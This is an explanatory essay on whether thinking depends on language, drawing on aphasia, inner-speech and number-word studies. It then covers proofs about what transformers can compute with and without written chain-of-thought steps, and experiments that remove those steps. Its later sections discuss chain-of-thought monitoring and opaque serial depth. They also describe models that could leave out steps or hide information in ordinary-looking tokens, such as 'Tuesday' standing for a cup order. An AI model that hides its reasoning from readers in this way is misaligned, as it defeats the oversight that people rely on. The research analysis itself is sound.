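Speech is easier to interfere with than imagery. Researchers can keep a participant's mouth busy, and a stroke can destroy someone's language while leaving many other abilities intact. Some people have grown up without words for exact numbers, or without any conventional language.

### A man who couldn't move

In 1913, the American psychologist John B. Watson suggested that thinking consists of small movements of the speech organs, too slight to hear. If he was right, a completely paralyzed person can't think.

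The anaesthetist Scott Smith put himself in that condition, though he wasn't trying to refute Watson. Doctors had begun to relax patients' muscles with curare, a South American arrow poison, and some believed that it also made them unconscious. The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* dates the experiment to 10 January 1946. Smith's colleagues gave him a purified extract, eventually reaching about two and a half times the dose that stops a person's breathing. They breathed for him and recorded his brain waves. He answered questions by moving part of an eyebrow until that was paralysed too. After the drug wore off, he correctly described what people had said and done while he lay motionless. He and his colleagues published the results in 1947.

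One person is enough to refute a claim about all thinking, but a defender of Watson could reply that following a conversation and remembering it takes less thought than working something out. More importantly, curare acts where nerves meet muscles. Smith's brain could still plan words that his mouth couldn't say, so he may have been talking to himself silently the whole time.

### Doing a task while repeating a word

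Repeating a syllable or a word like "the" during another task comes closer to blocking inner speech, because it occupies speech planning as well as the muscles. If participants do worse on the task, researchers infer that it needed something the repetition used up, as *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* explains. But doing two things at once is hard in any case, so a fair test also needs an equally demanding distraction without words, such as tapping a rhythm.

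*What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* gives an example of how much the choice of non-verbal distraction can affect a study's conclusion. In a false-belief task, participants predict what someone will do when she doesn't know, for instance, that an object is no longer where she left it. Newton and de Villiers found that a verbal distraction disrupted performance on this task but a non-verbal one didn't. When Dungan and Saxe made the two distractions more equal in difficulty, both disrupted performance to a similar degree.

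Carruthers used an experiment by Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) to argue that language combines information from different parts of the mind. The researchers hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, then turned participants round until they were disoriented. Participants who had to repeat recorded speech used the shape of the room but ignored the blue wall, so they often searched the diagonally opposite corner. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008) got this result only when participants didn't know in advance what the task would be. They also found that a spatial distraction impaired performance at least as much as the verbal one.

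Other effects look more reliable. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) report that, in experiments where people switch between adding and subtracting, repeating a word usually makes them worse at it when they have to remember which operation comes next, but not when a symbol or colour indicates it. Farmer, Berman and Fletcher (1986) found that repeatedly counting "one, two, three, four" aloud interfered with checking sentences about the order of two letters, but not with working out which hand of a rotated figure held a given shape.

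In 2023, Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed 101 studies of this kind. They concluded that silent language probably helps people remember things that have names, remind themselves what to do, and do mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps with understanding other people's beliefs or with reasoning that depends on visual detail. Even a real effect shows only that people were using words for the task, and they might have been able to do it another way.

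### Reasoning with severe aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often a stroke. In severe cases people can neither produce sentences nor understand them.

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with large areas of damage in the left hemisphere, which handles language in most people. The men couldn't reliably use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence, but they correctly solved arithmetic problems where order also matters, as it does in subtraction (12 − 5 isn't 5 − 12). They could also handle brackets, which place one calculation inside another, much like a clause within a sentence. They did this with Arabic numerals, but had some difficulty with number words.

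Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier shown a man with severe aphasia a familiar container with something unexpected in it. He understood that a newcomer would expect the usual contents. Apperly and colleagues, in *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning*, report the same ability in a patient known as PH. He made almost no mistakes, although he had trouble with sentences like "she thinks that the ball is in the box". Some psychologists think that children learn to reason about beliefs through such sentences. PH also passed a wordless test about what one person thinks another person believes.

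*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reports that some people with severe aphasia can plan, find their way around, and reason about causes and logic. The researchers who tested them confirmed that they had lost words and grammar, not just the ability to speak or hear.

People with aphasia who can still calculate aren't typical. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* cites extensive research showing that many people with aphasia have substantial difficulty with numbers. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that the difficulty is worst in global aphasia, which affects every part of language. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that this is to be expected, because the brain areas for language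 lie close to those for other kinds of thinking and one stroke can damage both. That is a good answer to the question of whether calculation requires language, since even a few people who calculate without language show that it can be done, however many others lose both abilities.

In patients who do have difficulty, some kinds of arithmetic are more impaired than others. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a comparison of 28 healthy people with 14 who had logopenic aphasia, a progressive disease that makes it hard to find words and repeat sentences. The patients were weakest at calculation but could still judge fairly well which of two numbers was larger. Their scores on language tests didn't fully account for the problem. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* mentions a patient who had Broca's aphasia, which mainly affects speaking, and a poor memory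 for words. This patient was very bad at recalling arithmetic facts but excellent at deriving one from another, as one might get 6 × 7 by adding 6 to 36.

Language might still have contributed to the successes in several ways. Benn and colleagues (2013), in *Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation*, raise the possibility that patients' brains reorganize after the damage, so that calculation no longer works as it did. People who have trouble speaking may also keep some inner speech. In the pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants said they used it often, and one described seeing the words as if on a teleprompter. Inner speech probably can't explain how the men who had lost grammar succeeded, but single words or numerals might have been enough for some tasks.

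These people lost language as adults, and a stroke doesn't undo what they had learned through decades of schooling and conversation. As The Psychologist pointed out about Varley's three men, they might have needed language to learn mathematics in the first place.

### What brain scans add

Researchers can test whether healthy people, whose language is intact, use it when they reason. They first find each participant's language areas by comparing brain activity during reading or listening with activity during a similar task without meaning, such as reading made-up words. Then they measure activity in those areas while the participant does a different task.

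Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) tested 15 people on two kinds of inference. One depended on words such as "if", "or" and "not", and the other on rearranging who gave what to whom. Only the second engaged the classical language areas more than checking the grammar of the same sentences did. Amalric and Dehaene (2016) had 15 mathematicians judge whether spoken statements from advanced mathematics were true, false or meaningless. While the mathematicians thought about their answers, the active brain areas were ones that also respond to numbers and simple arithmetic, not the language areas. Fedorenko and colleagues report the same pattern for working memory, for understanding computer code and for every other kind of thinking tested so far.

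This may be compatible with the finding that repeating a word disrupts mental arithmetic. Fedorenko and colleagues define the language network by its response to meaning and grammar, and the areas that plan the movements of speech lie outside it. Someone who keeps a number in mind by silently repeating it may depend mostly on speech planning, which repeating "the" would disrupt, and show little activity in the language network. Low activity in the language network is therefore evidence against reasoning in sentences, but much weaker evidence against using the sound of a word to remember something.

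### Is language for communication?

Fedorenko and colleagues go further and argue that language is mainly a tool for communication. They cite evidence from aphasia and brain scans, and also point out that good language skills don't guarantee good reasoning. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, for example, can have intellectual disabilities and still speak nearly normally.

They also argue from the design of languages. Frequent words tend to be short, and word order tends to keep related words close together. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between related words add up to 13 in English and 15 in Japanese word order, but to 20 or more in two orders that languages rarely use. Ambiguity is also useful, because listeners can fill in what they already know and speakers can reuse short words. They argue that ambiguity would be surprising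 if we thought in language, since our thoughts don't seem ambiguous to us.

These features are good evidence that communication has shaped language. They are weaker evidence of how people use it now, because a tool made for one purpose can serve another. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that some of these features could have other causes, and short words would also help someone rehearsing silently.

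Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, rejects the question of what language is for. He compares language to art, which can communicate but doesn't exist in order to do so. In his view, language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. This could be true of thoughts that nobody would have had without language, such as a physicist's thoughts about neutrinos. It is harder to square with PH, unless reasoning about what other people believe doesn't count as thought in the relevant sense. (Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, takes such patients as support for Fodor's Mentalese, but they could equally be thinking in some other format.)

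### People who report little inner speech

From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire, Nedergaard and Lupyan recruited 47 who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little. This let them study the question without relying on brain damage or distractions.

Participants saw five words one after another and then typed them in order. With unrelated words, the group with more inner speech got 4.19 right on average, and the group with less got 3.69. Participants also looked at pairs of pictures and decided whether the names rhymed. For pairs like "bone" and "cone", which are spelled alike, the group with more inner speech scored 92% and the other group 84%. The two groups did equally well at switching between adding and subtracting, even without a reminder. They were also equally fast at telling apart two pictures of the same kind of animal, where the shared name might have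 slowed them down.

The gap between the groups disappeared among participants who said they had talked out loud during the memory and rhyming tasks. This suggests that silent and spoken words serve the same function. However, participants chose whether to talk, and Nedergaard and Lupyan warn that the sample was small for detecting such interactions.

The result for switching is surprising because repeating a word disrupts task switching in other studies. A likely explanation, given in a University of Copenhagen press release (2024), is that some participants tapped with the index finger for one task and the middle finger for the other. They still used an intermediate step, a movement instead of a word.

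Nedergaard and Lupyan call the absence of inner speech "anendophasia". Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, objects that neither their results nor earlier ones show that anyone lacks inner speech completely. That seems right, since they selected people for low questionnaire scores, not for a complete absence of inner speech. Hurlburt (2026), in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, adds that anendophasia is a matter of experience and not a construct. The questionnaire is a weakness, because students estimated that they had far more inner speech than Hurlburt's beeper method found. The differences on the tests show that the questionnaire measures something, though it may not be how often people talk to themselves.

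### Exact numbers without number words

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) asked 14 of them to match a row of four to ten spools of thread with the same number of balloons. They made almost no mistakes when they could put a balloon next to each spool. When the experimenter hid the spools first, or dropped objects one at a time into a can, their answers were only roughly right.

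These participants seem to have understood what an exact match between two rows is, but they couldn't remember the exact number. In another village, Everett and Madora (2012) found mistakes even in the simplest matching task. They suspected that people in the village tested earlier had learned some invented number words. If so, the Pirahã may have needed number words to match rows exactly as well as to remember how many objects there were.

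The Pirahã and people in Boston differ in many ways besides number words, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of those words. But Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) produced much the same errors in English speakers by giving them a verbal distraction. A non-verbal distraction adjusted to be equally hard for each person didn't have this effect. The words mattered most while participants were taking in the quantity.

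Nicaraguan homesigners are deaf, have never learned a conventional sign language, and communicate with gestures they made up with their families. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) tested four adults who had jobs, handled money and lived among people who count. They held up fingers to communicate quantities, but the number of fingers was often only approximately right for quantities above three. They had the same problem when matching one set of objects with another. So living in a society that uses numbers isn't enough to learn exact numbers above three. The homesigners may have lacked a memorized counting sequence more than language in general, since people can know thousands of words without knowing how to count.

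Other kinds of thinking depend less on growing up with language. Fedorenko and colleagues describe deaf children whose parents couldn't sign and who had little or no language for years. This harmed the children, and some of their reasoning developed late, but they could still learn mathematics and work out chains of causes. Such children have to learn most of what they know about the world without anyone telling them, so it is hard to say whether a delay comes from a lack of words or a lack of information.

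Some children also manage exact numbers without words for them. Butterworth, Reeve and colleagues (2008) tested four- to seven-year-old speakers of Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, two Australian languages with few number words. The children were as good as English-speaking children at laying out the number of counters they had just seen. Many reproduced the pattern the counters had made.

### Calculating on an imagined abacus

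Experts at the mental abacus use this kind of spatial memory to calculate. They learn on a real abacus and later picture it. Each column of a Japanese abacus has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To add 68 to 340, the expert starts by picturing three one-beads raised in the hundreds column and four in the tens. Adding six tens to the four makes ten, so the tens column empties and a fourth bead moves up in the hundreds. The expert then adds the five-bead and three one-beads in the units column, and the beads show 408.

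Frank and Barner (2012) studied children in India who had been trained to calculate by picturing an abacus. Repeating speech while calculating disrupted these children relatively little, but it disrupted people who hadn't learned the method much more. The children seemed to store each abacus column as a separate unit and could keep only about three or four columns in mind. Hatano, Miyake and Binks (1977) had found that expert abacus users could answer simple questions while they calculated.

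The children show that a person can hold and change exact numbers without saying them silently. They knew number words before they learned the abacus, so they don't show that anyone could acquire exact numbers from beads alone. They still use intermediate steps, because they picture the beads after each move.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it in silence. Those who simply said whatever came to mind tended to be slower but performed about as well as the silent ones. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

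Ericsson's explanation is that people who think aloud only say what they already have in mind. If they were going to talk to themselves anyway, doing it audibly wouldn't add anything. The comparison is between spoken and unspoken thinking, so we can't conclude from it that people think just as well without words.

People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than people who worked silently. In an early example, Gagné and Smith (1962) gave teenage boys a puzzle that involved moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Boys who had to give a reason for each move needed fewer moves than boys who didn't. Looking for a reason makes people consider things they would otherwise skip, so the extra thinking probably helps more than the talking does.

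### What the affected tasks have in common

Most of the tasks that people do worse without words require them to remember something exact that they can no longer see, such as a list of words, a number of spools or the next operation. The difficulty often disappears when the information stays in view, as with the coloured cues and the balloons next to the spools. This may also partly explain why Varley's patients could calculate, since written numerals don't have to be remembered. Rhyming is an exception, because it depends on the sounds of the words themselves.

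Reasoning about causes, other people's beliefs and logical relations holds up much better. It also requires people to keep several things in mind, but they may not need to keep them as exactly. Someone can follow a story about a misplaced ball with a rough memory of the room. But a person multiplying 17 by 24 in her head has to remember 340 while she works out 17 × 4, and an answer based on "about 340" will be wrong. She can keep the number in mind by repeating it silently or by picturing it on an abacus.

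## Proofs of what a language model can compute without writing steps

A language model runs a fixed number of layers before it writes each token. Engineers know exactly which operations a layer performs, so mathematicians can prove limits on what any such model can compute in one forward pass, whatever its training. These limits restrict serial work, where each step needs the result of the one before, much more than parallel work, where the steps can all happen at once.

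### Depth and size

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, so a single worker needs seven rounds. Four workers need three, because they can add four pairs at the same time, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. With enough workers, a thousand numbers take ten rounds, since each round halves the number left. But if every step needs the previous result and there is no shortcut, a thousand steps take a thousand rounds, however many workers there are.

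Computer scientists study this with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to the number of rounds. Almost any problem has a shallow circuit if size doesn't matter, because the circuit can contain a table with the answer to every possible input. For 100 yes-or-no inputs, that table would have $2^{100}$ entries. So theorists usually study circuits of polynomial size, in which the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

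The theorems about transformers use four classes of problems, each of which contains the ones before it:

- $\mathsf{AC}^0$: problems for polynomial-size circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is. The gates compute "and", "or" and "not".
- $\mathsf{TC}^0$: the same, but with additional gates that check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are 1.
- $\mathsf{NC}^1$: problems for circuits whose gates have at most two inputs each and whose depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$.
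- $\mathsf{P}$: problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even if it has to do them all in order.

Although $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits have constant depth, they can add up a long list of numbers and multiply two numbers of any length. Multiplication can therefore be done in parallel, whether the problem is 17 × 24 or the product of two numbers with a thousand digits each.

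### One forward pass

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that, for a text of $n$ tokens, the model stores each number with on the order of $\log n$ bits of precision, which is enough to give every position in the text its own number. Attention adds up contributions from the tokens so far, and a $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit can add up $n$ numbers at constant depth. The rest of a layer works on each token separately. Each layer therefore needs constant depth, and so does a fixed stack of layers.

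Lower precision tightens the limit. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists a result by London and Kanade that transformers with constant precision stay within $\mathsf{AC}^0$ if they round after every operation. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ includes problems that transformers can't solve even at the higher precision, so that limit is probably too loose.

### What written steps add

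A model can compute more if it can write before it answers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how many tokens the model writes. With a number of tokens proportional to $n$, it can imitate any machine that reads the input once and has a fixed number of internal states. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$. It can solve all of these because it can write out a computer's work step by step, and no others because an ordinary computer could run all the forward passes in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes how the written tokens record the machine's state and memory contents.

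Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). A transformer can simulate a circuit of $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, one for the output of each gate. Each forward pass only has to look up a gate's inputs among the earlier tokens and combine them. The model needs only a constant number of layers and constant precision, although its width has to grow in proportion to $\log n$.

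A very short chain adds nothing of this kind. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves this for chains of about $\log n$ tokens whose steps a $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit can check. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, there are

$$2^{c\log_2 n} = n^c$$

possible chains of length $c\log_2 n$. That is a polynomial number, so a circuit can try every chain at once and keep the one in which each token correctly follows from those before it. This is a good example of how generous "polynomial" can be. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, as in Google's Gemma 3 models, the number of chains of length $\log_2 n$ is $n^{18}$. For a text of a thousand tokens, that is $10^{54}$ chains, so nobody could build the circuit.

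For longer chains, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) examines whether more steps always add power. One of its lemmas can be used to prove that $n^2$ steps are more powerful than $n$. The lemma implies that if $n^2$ steps were no better than $n$, then $n^3$ would be no better than $n^2$. Repeating the argument would show that $n$ steps are enough for every problem in $\mathsf{P}$. That is impossible, because some problems in $\mathsf{P}$ provably take longer than a computer would need to run a model for $n$ steps.

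### Five cups

The standard example of a task that seems to need written steps is a long list of permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Imagine five cups in a row, A to E, and a list of instructions for moving them. The question is which order they end up in. A model that can write may simply write down the row after each instruction:

> Start: ABCDE
>
> Swap the first two: BACDE
>
> Move the last cup to the front: EBACD
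>
> Swap the second and the fifth: EDACB
>
> Reverse the first three: ADECB

Each line depends only on the previous line and one instruction, so a single forward pass is enough to compute it. Li and colleagues use partial results like these as the chain of thought for this problem.

A model that has to answer at once can't follow a long list of instructions one by one, but it can merge them. The first two instructions together take the cups from places 5, 2, 1, 3 and 4, in that order. The last two take them from places 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The model can work out both results at the same time because neither depends on the other. Merging them gives 1, 4, 5, 3, 2, which turns ABCDE into ADECB in one step. Each round of merging halves the number of instructions, so a thousand instructions take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds therefore grows slowly with the length of the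 list, but the model has a fixed number of layers.

The merging method shows that the problem is in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the problem is also as hard as anything in that class, so a $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit for the five cups would give $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits for every problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Therefore, no transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can solve the problem at every length unless $\mathsf{TC}^0 = \mathsf{NC}^1$, as *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) also states. The argument doesn't work with four cups, because their rearrangements break down into simpler parts that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits can handle.

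Because the theorem is about solving lists "at every length", it shows only that a model the size of Gemma 3 27B would fail on lists that are long enough. It doesn't rule out that such a model could, without writing anything, solve every list it can read. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and accepts texts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Even if every token were an instruction, merging them would take only 17 rounds, which leaves more than three layers for each round.

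### Blank tokens

A transformer can be given blank tokens, such as a row of dots, in place of written steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that with polynomially many blank tokens, a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, transformers can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. London and Kanade reach the same result in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), and show that with constant precision the class is exactly $\mathsf{AC}^0$.

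More dots allow a larger circuit, because each dot's column of activations can act as a gate. But the added computation runs in parallel, so it doesn't increase the number of sequential steps, as in the example of 17 × 24. Dots would let the model solve the five-cups problem at every length only if $\mathsf{TC}^0 = \mathsf{NC}^1$.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that these results hold for different kinds of attention and different widths, provided the model has enough memory per token to tell the positions apart. Whether trained models use blank tokens this way has to be tested by experiment.

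### Which conclusions are certain

Several of these results need no unproved assumption. A transformer without written steps can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and adding blank tokens doesn't change that limit. With polynomially many written steps, it can solve the problems in $\mathsf{P}$. But nobody has proved that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{P}$ are different. If they are the same, a model with enough blank tokens could solve everything that a model with a polynomially long chain of thought can solve.

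At constant precision, there is a complete proof that writing steps helps. Theorists proved in the 1980s that $\mathsf{AC}^0$ circuits can't tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If they could solve the five-cup problem, they could also do this. If each 1 becomes "swap the first two cups" and each 0 becomes "leave the cups alone", the cups end up as BACDE exactly when the number of ones is odd. So $\mathsf{AC}^0$ circuits can't solve the five-cup problem either, and a model with constant precision can't solve it at every length without writing steps.

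At logarithmic precision, the claim about the cups depends on $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) relies on the same assumption and describes it as widely believed but unproved. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still called it a central open problem to show that some specific problem needs $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits of more than polynomial size. No proof or refutation of $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$ seems to have appeared since, although AI systems settled several famous questions in the same field in autumn 2026.

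The exponential-time hypothesis was a conjecture about how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula can be true, and researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. In October, OpenAI proved it false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The proof doesn't bear directly on $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but it is a reason to trust other widely believed conjectures less.

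In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that $\mathsf{VP} \neq \mathsf{VNP}$, as theorists expected. This is a counterpart of $\mathsf{P} \neq \mathsf{NP}$ for circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes. Scott Aaronson is more hopeful in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He points out that the proofs should get around the "natural proofs" barrier, which rules out many known methods for proving such limits. The same barrier is one reason it has been so difficult to prove limits on $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

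A paper on matrix multiplication that OpenAI published in November also contains an apparent proof that any circuit that checks a list of $n$ items for duplicates needs at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates, for some positive $a$. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, earlier bounds for general circuits solving comparable problems grew only in proportion to $n$, but independent specialists have yet to verify the new bound. Even if it holds, $n(\log n)^a$ is well within polynomial size, and separating $\mathsf{TC}^0$ from $\mathsf{NC}^1$ would require showing that a problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$ needs more than polynomially many gates at constant depth.

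### Why long serial reasoning has to go through the text

Korbak and colleagues base an argument about real models on the same facts. It goes roughly like this:

1. Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never down to an earlier layer.
2. So a chain of dependent steps that is too long for one trip through the layers must pass through a written token.
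3. Sufficiently hard tasks require such chains.
4. So when a model succeeds at such a task, its text contains information that it used.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from how a transformer works and would hold even if $\mathsf{TC}^0 = \mathsf{NC}^1$. Only step 3 is uncertain. Korbak and colleagues support it by citing Li and colleagues' result that a chain of thought makes transformers strictly more powerful, but at logarithmic precision that result still depends on an unproved assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Theorists showed in 1987 that this planning problem has no shallow circuits of polynomial size if certain widely held conjectures are true.

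The argument applies only where a model needs to write, not where it merely tends to. The difference matters to anyone who reads chains of thought to find out what a model is doing, because a tendency can disappear even if the model's design stays the same, while a need can't. Korbak and colleagues mention that a model might start to leave out important steps if its training penalizes long chains. They don't know how much of the useful information in present chains comes from need and how much from tendency.

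### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah define a system's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens.

To calculate it, they treat the model as a circuit whose gates do one small thing each. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function to a single number. The depth of a network that computes a function $f$ is

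$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over all the circuits that compute $f$ and whose size is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. In other words, one takes the shallowest circuit of reasonable size and measures its longest path. Opaque serial depth is the largest such value for any stretch between readable points.

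Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The last step in each hidden unit is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part | Operations in order | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
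| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

For Gemma 3 27B, the same method gives

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum length, $\log_2 T$ is about 17, and the depth comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, because attention can add up the contributions of all the tokens in pairs.

Each of the 11,662 steps is a single operation on one or two numbers, and a layer uses nearly 200 of them, so the figure is not a count of reasoning steps. It is also only an upper bound. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is too hard, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure one they can construct, and a shallower one may exist. Their automatic calculator, which misses some shortcuts, gives 14,856 for the same model. So the figure is useful for comparing designs, but not for predicting which tasks the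 model can do without writing steps.

The differences are largest when a system can pass activations forward without turning them into words. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the number of values in each token's list, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of steps in the chain of thought.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most like |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
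| Recurrent layers, which carry a state from each token to the next | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Chain of thought made of activations instead of words | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Unreadable memory that lasts from one query to the next | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In a recurrent design, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its logarithm. If Gemma 3 27B fed its final activations back into its first layer a hundred times without writing a word, the bound would rise from 11,662 to over a million. The researchers assume that nobody can read those activations, which may not always be true.

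Serial work requires repetition, and written words are only one way to get it. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports a proof that a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. For the five cups, a number of loops proportional to $\log n$ would be enough. The proof does not show whether such models work well in practice.

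### From theorems to trained models

A proof that a transformer could do something doesn't mean that training will produce one that does. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point about their own results. The limits they prove apply to every model of the kind they describe, but the theorem that polynomially many steps reach $\mathsf{P}$ shows only that suitable weights exist. Similarly, a 62-layer model could in principle merge the instructions for the cups in one pass, but training might not produce a model that does so.

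It is also hard to tell how much depth a real task requires. A task usually done step by step may have a much shallower solution, as multiplication does. Another example is bipartite matching, where the task is to pair everyone off between two groups, if possible, given a list of who is willing to pair up with whom. Computer scientists have long known efficient methods, but whether a fast parallel method could work without random choices was an open question from the 1980s until June 2026, when five researchers found one, as Aaronson explains in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (2026). The new method's depth still grows with the input, so it doesn't put matching in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but it shows that a shallower solution can take decades to find. Nobody has defined the kinds of questions people ask language models, such as what is wrong with a contract, precisely enough to prove anything about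 the depth they require.

Finally, a token that a model needs may not mean what it appears to mean, as with the Catalan numbers stored ten too high. Five cups can stand in 120 different orders, so a model could keep track of them with any 120 words, using "Tuesday" for the order ADECB, for example. Korbak and colleagues think that learning from human text makes such private meanings unlikely at present. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a developer who trained a model to hide information in ordinary-looking text would eventually succeed. Their figure of 11,662 is based on the assumption that people can read the tokens. If they can't, the opaque part of the computation is the whole chain of thought rather than a single forward pass.

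## Experiments that remove the written steps or replace them with filler

The most direct test of whether a trained model needs its written steps is to remove them and check whether it still answers correctly. However, the model may fail only because the format is unfamiliar, or succeed only because it memorized the answer.

### The first controls

In their 2022 paper on chain of thought, Wei and colleagues tested language models with and without written steps. Before each question, they showed the model a few examples with either worked steps or only answers, and the model followed the pattern. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 17.9% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K when it answered directly and 56.9% when it wrote steps. On problems that took a single operation, it scored 94.1% either way. Much smaller models did slightly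 worse on GSM8K with steps, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

Written steps might help for reasons that have little to do with their content, so Wei and colleagues tried three other kinds of example. The table shows the results for LaMDA, a smaller Google model. In the coin task, some people flip a coin and others don't, and the model has to say whether the coin is still heads up.

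| What the examples contained | GSM8K | Coin task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 49.0% |
| Worked steps, then answer | 14.3% | 99.6% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then worked steps | 6.1% | 50.2% |

The dots didn't help. This is evidence against working room as the explanation, but not strong evidence, because there were only as many dots as characters in the equation and nothing in LaMDA's training had prepared it to use them. The last row tests whether examples full of reasoning merely help the model recall relevant knowledge. These examples contained the same reasoning, but the model did no better than with answers alone. The benefit came from writing its own steps before it answered.

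Equations alone improved scores on easier problem sets, but not on GSM8K. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20. With full steps, LaMDA worked out that he scored 5 points in the second part and 9 in total. With only an equation, it wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. Wei and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of turning the story into an equation, and this equation does take 25% of the 20 minutes instead of the 4 points. But 4 + 20 × 0.25 is 9, which happens to be the correct answer, so the model also got the arithmetic wrong.

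### Which tasks depend on written steps

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of results with and without written steps from 110 papers to see how far the benefit extends beyond arithmetic. Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, such as sorting words, by 12.3 points in mathematics and by 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them. Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Steps added as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K but made almost no difference to accuracy on questions about common sense or reading comprehension.

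On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement from writing out intermediate steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

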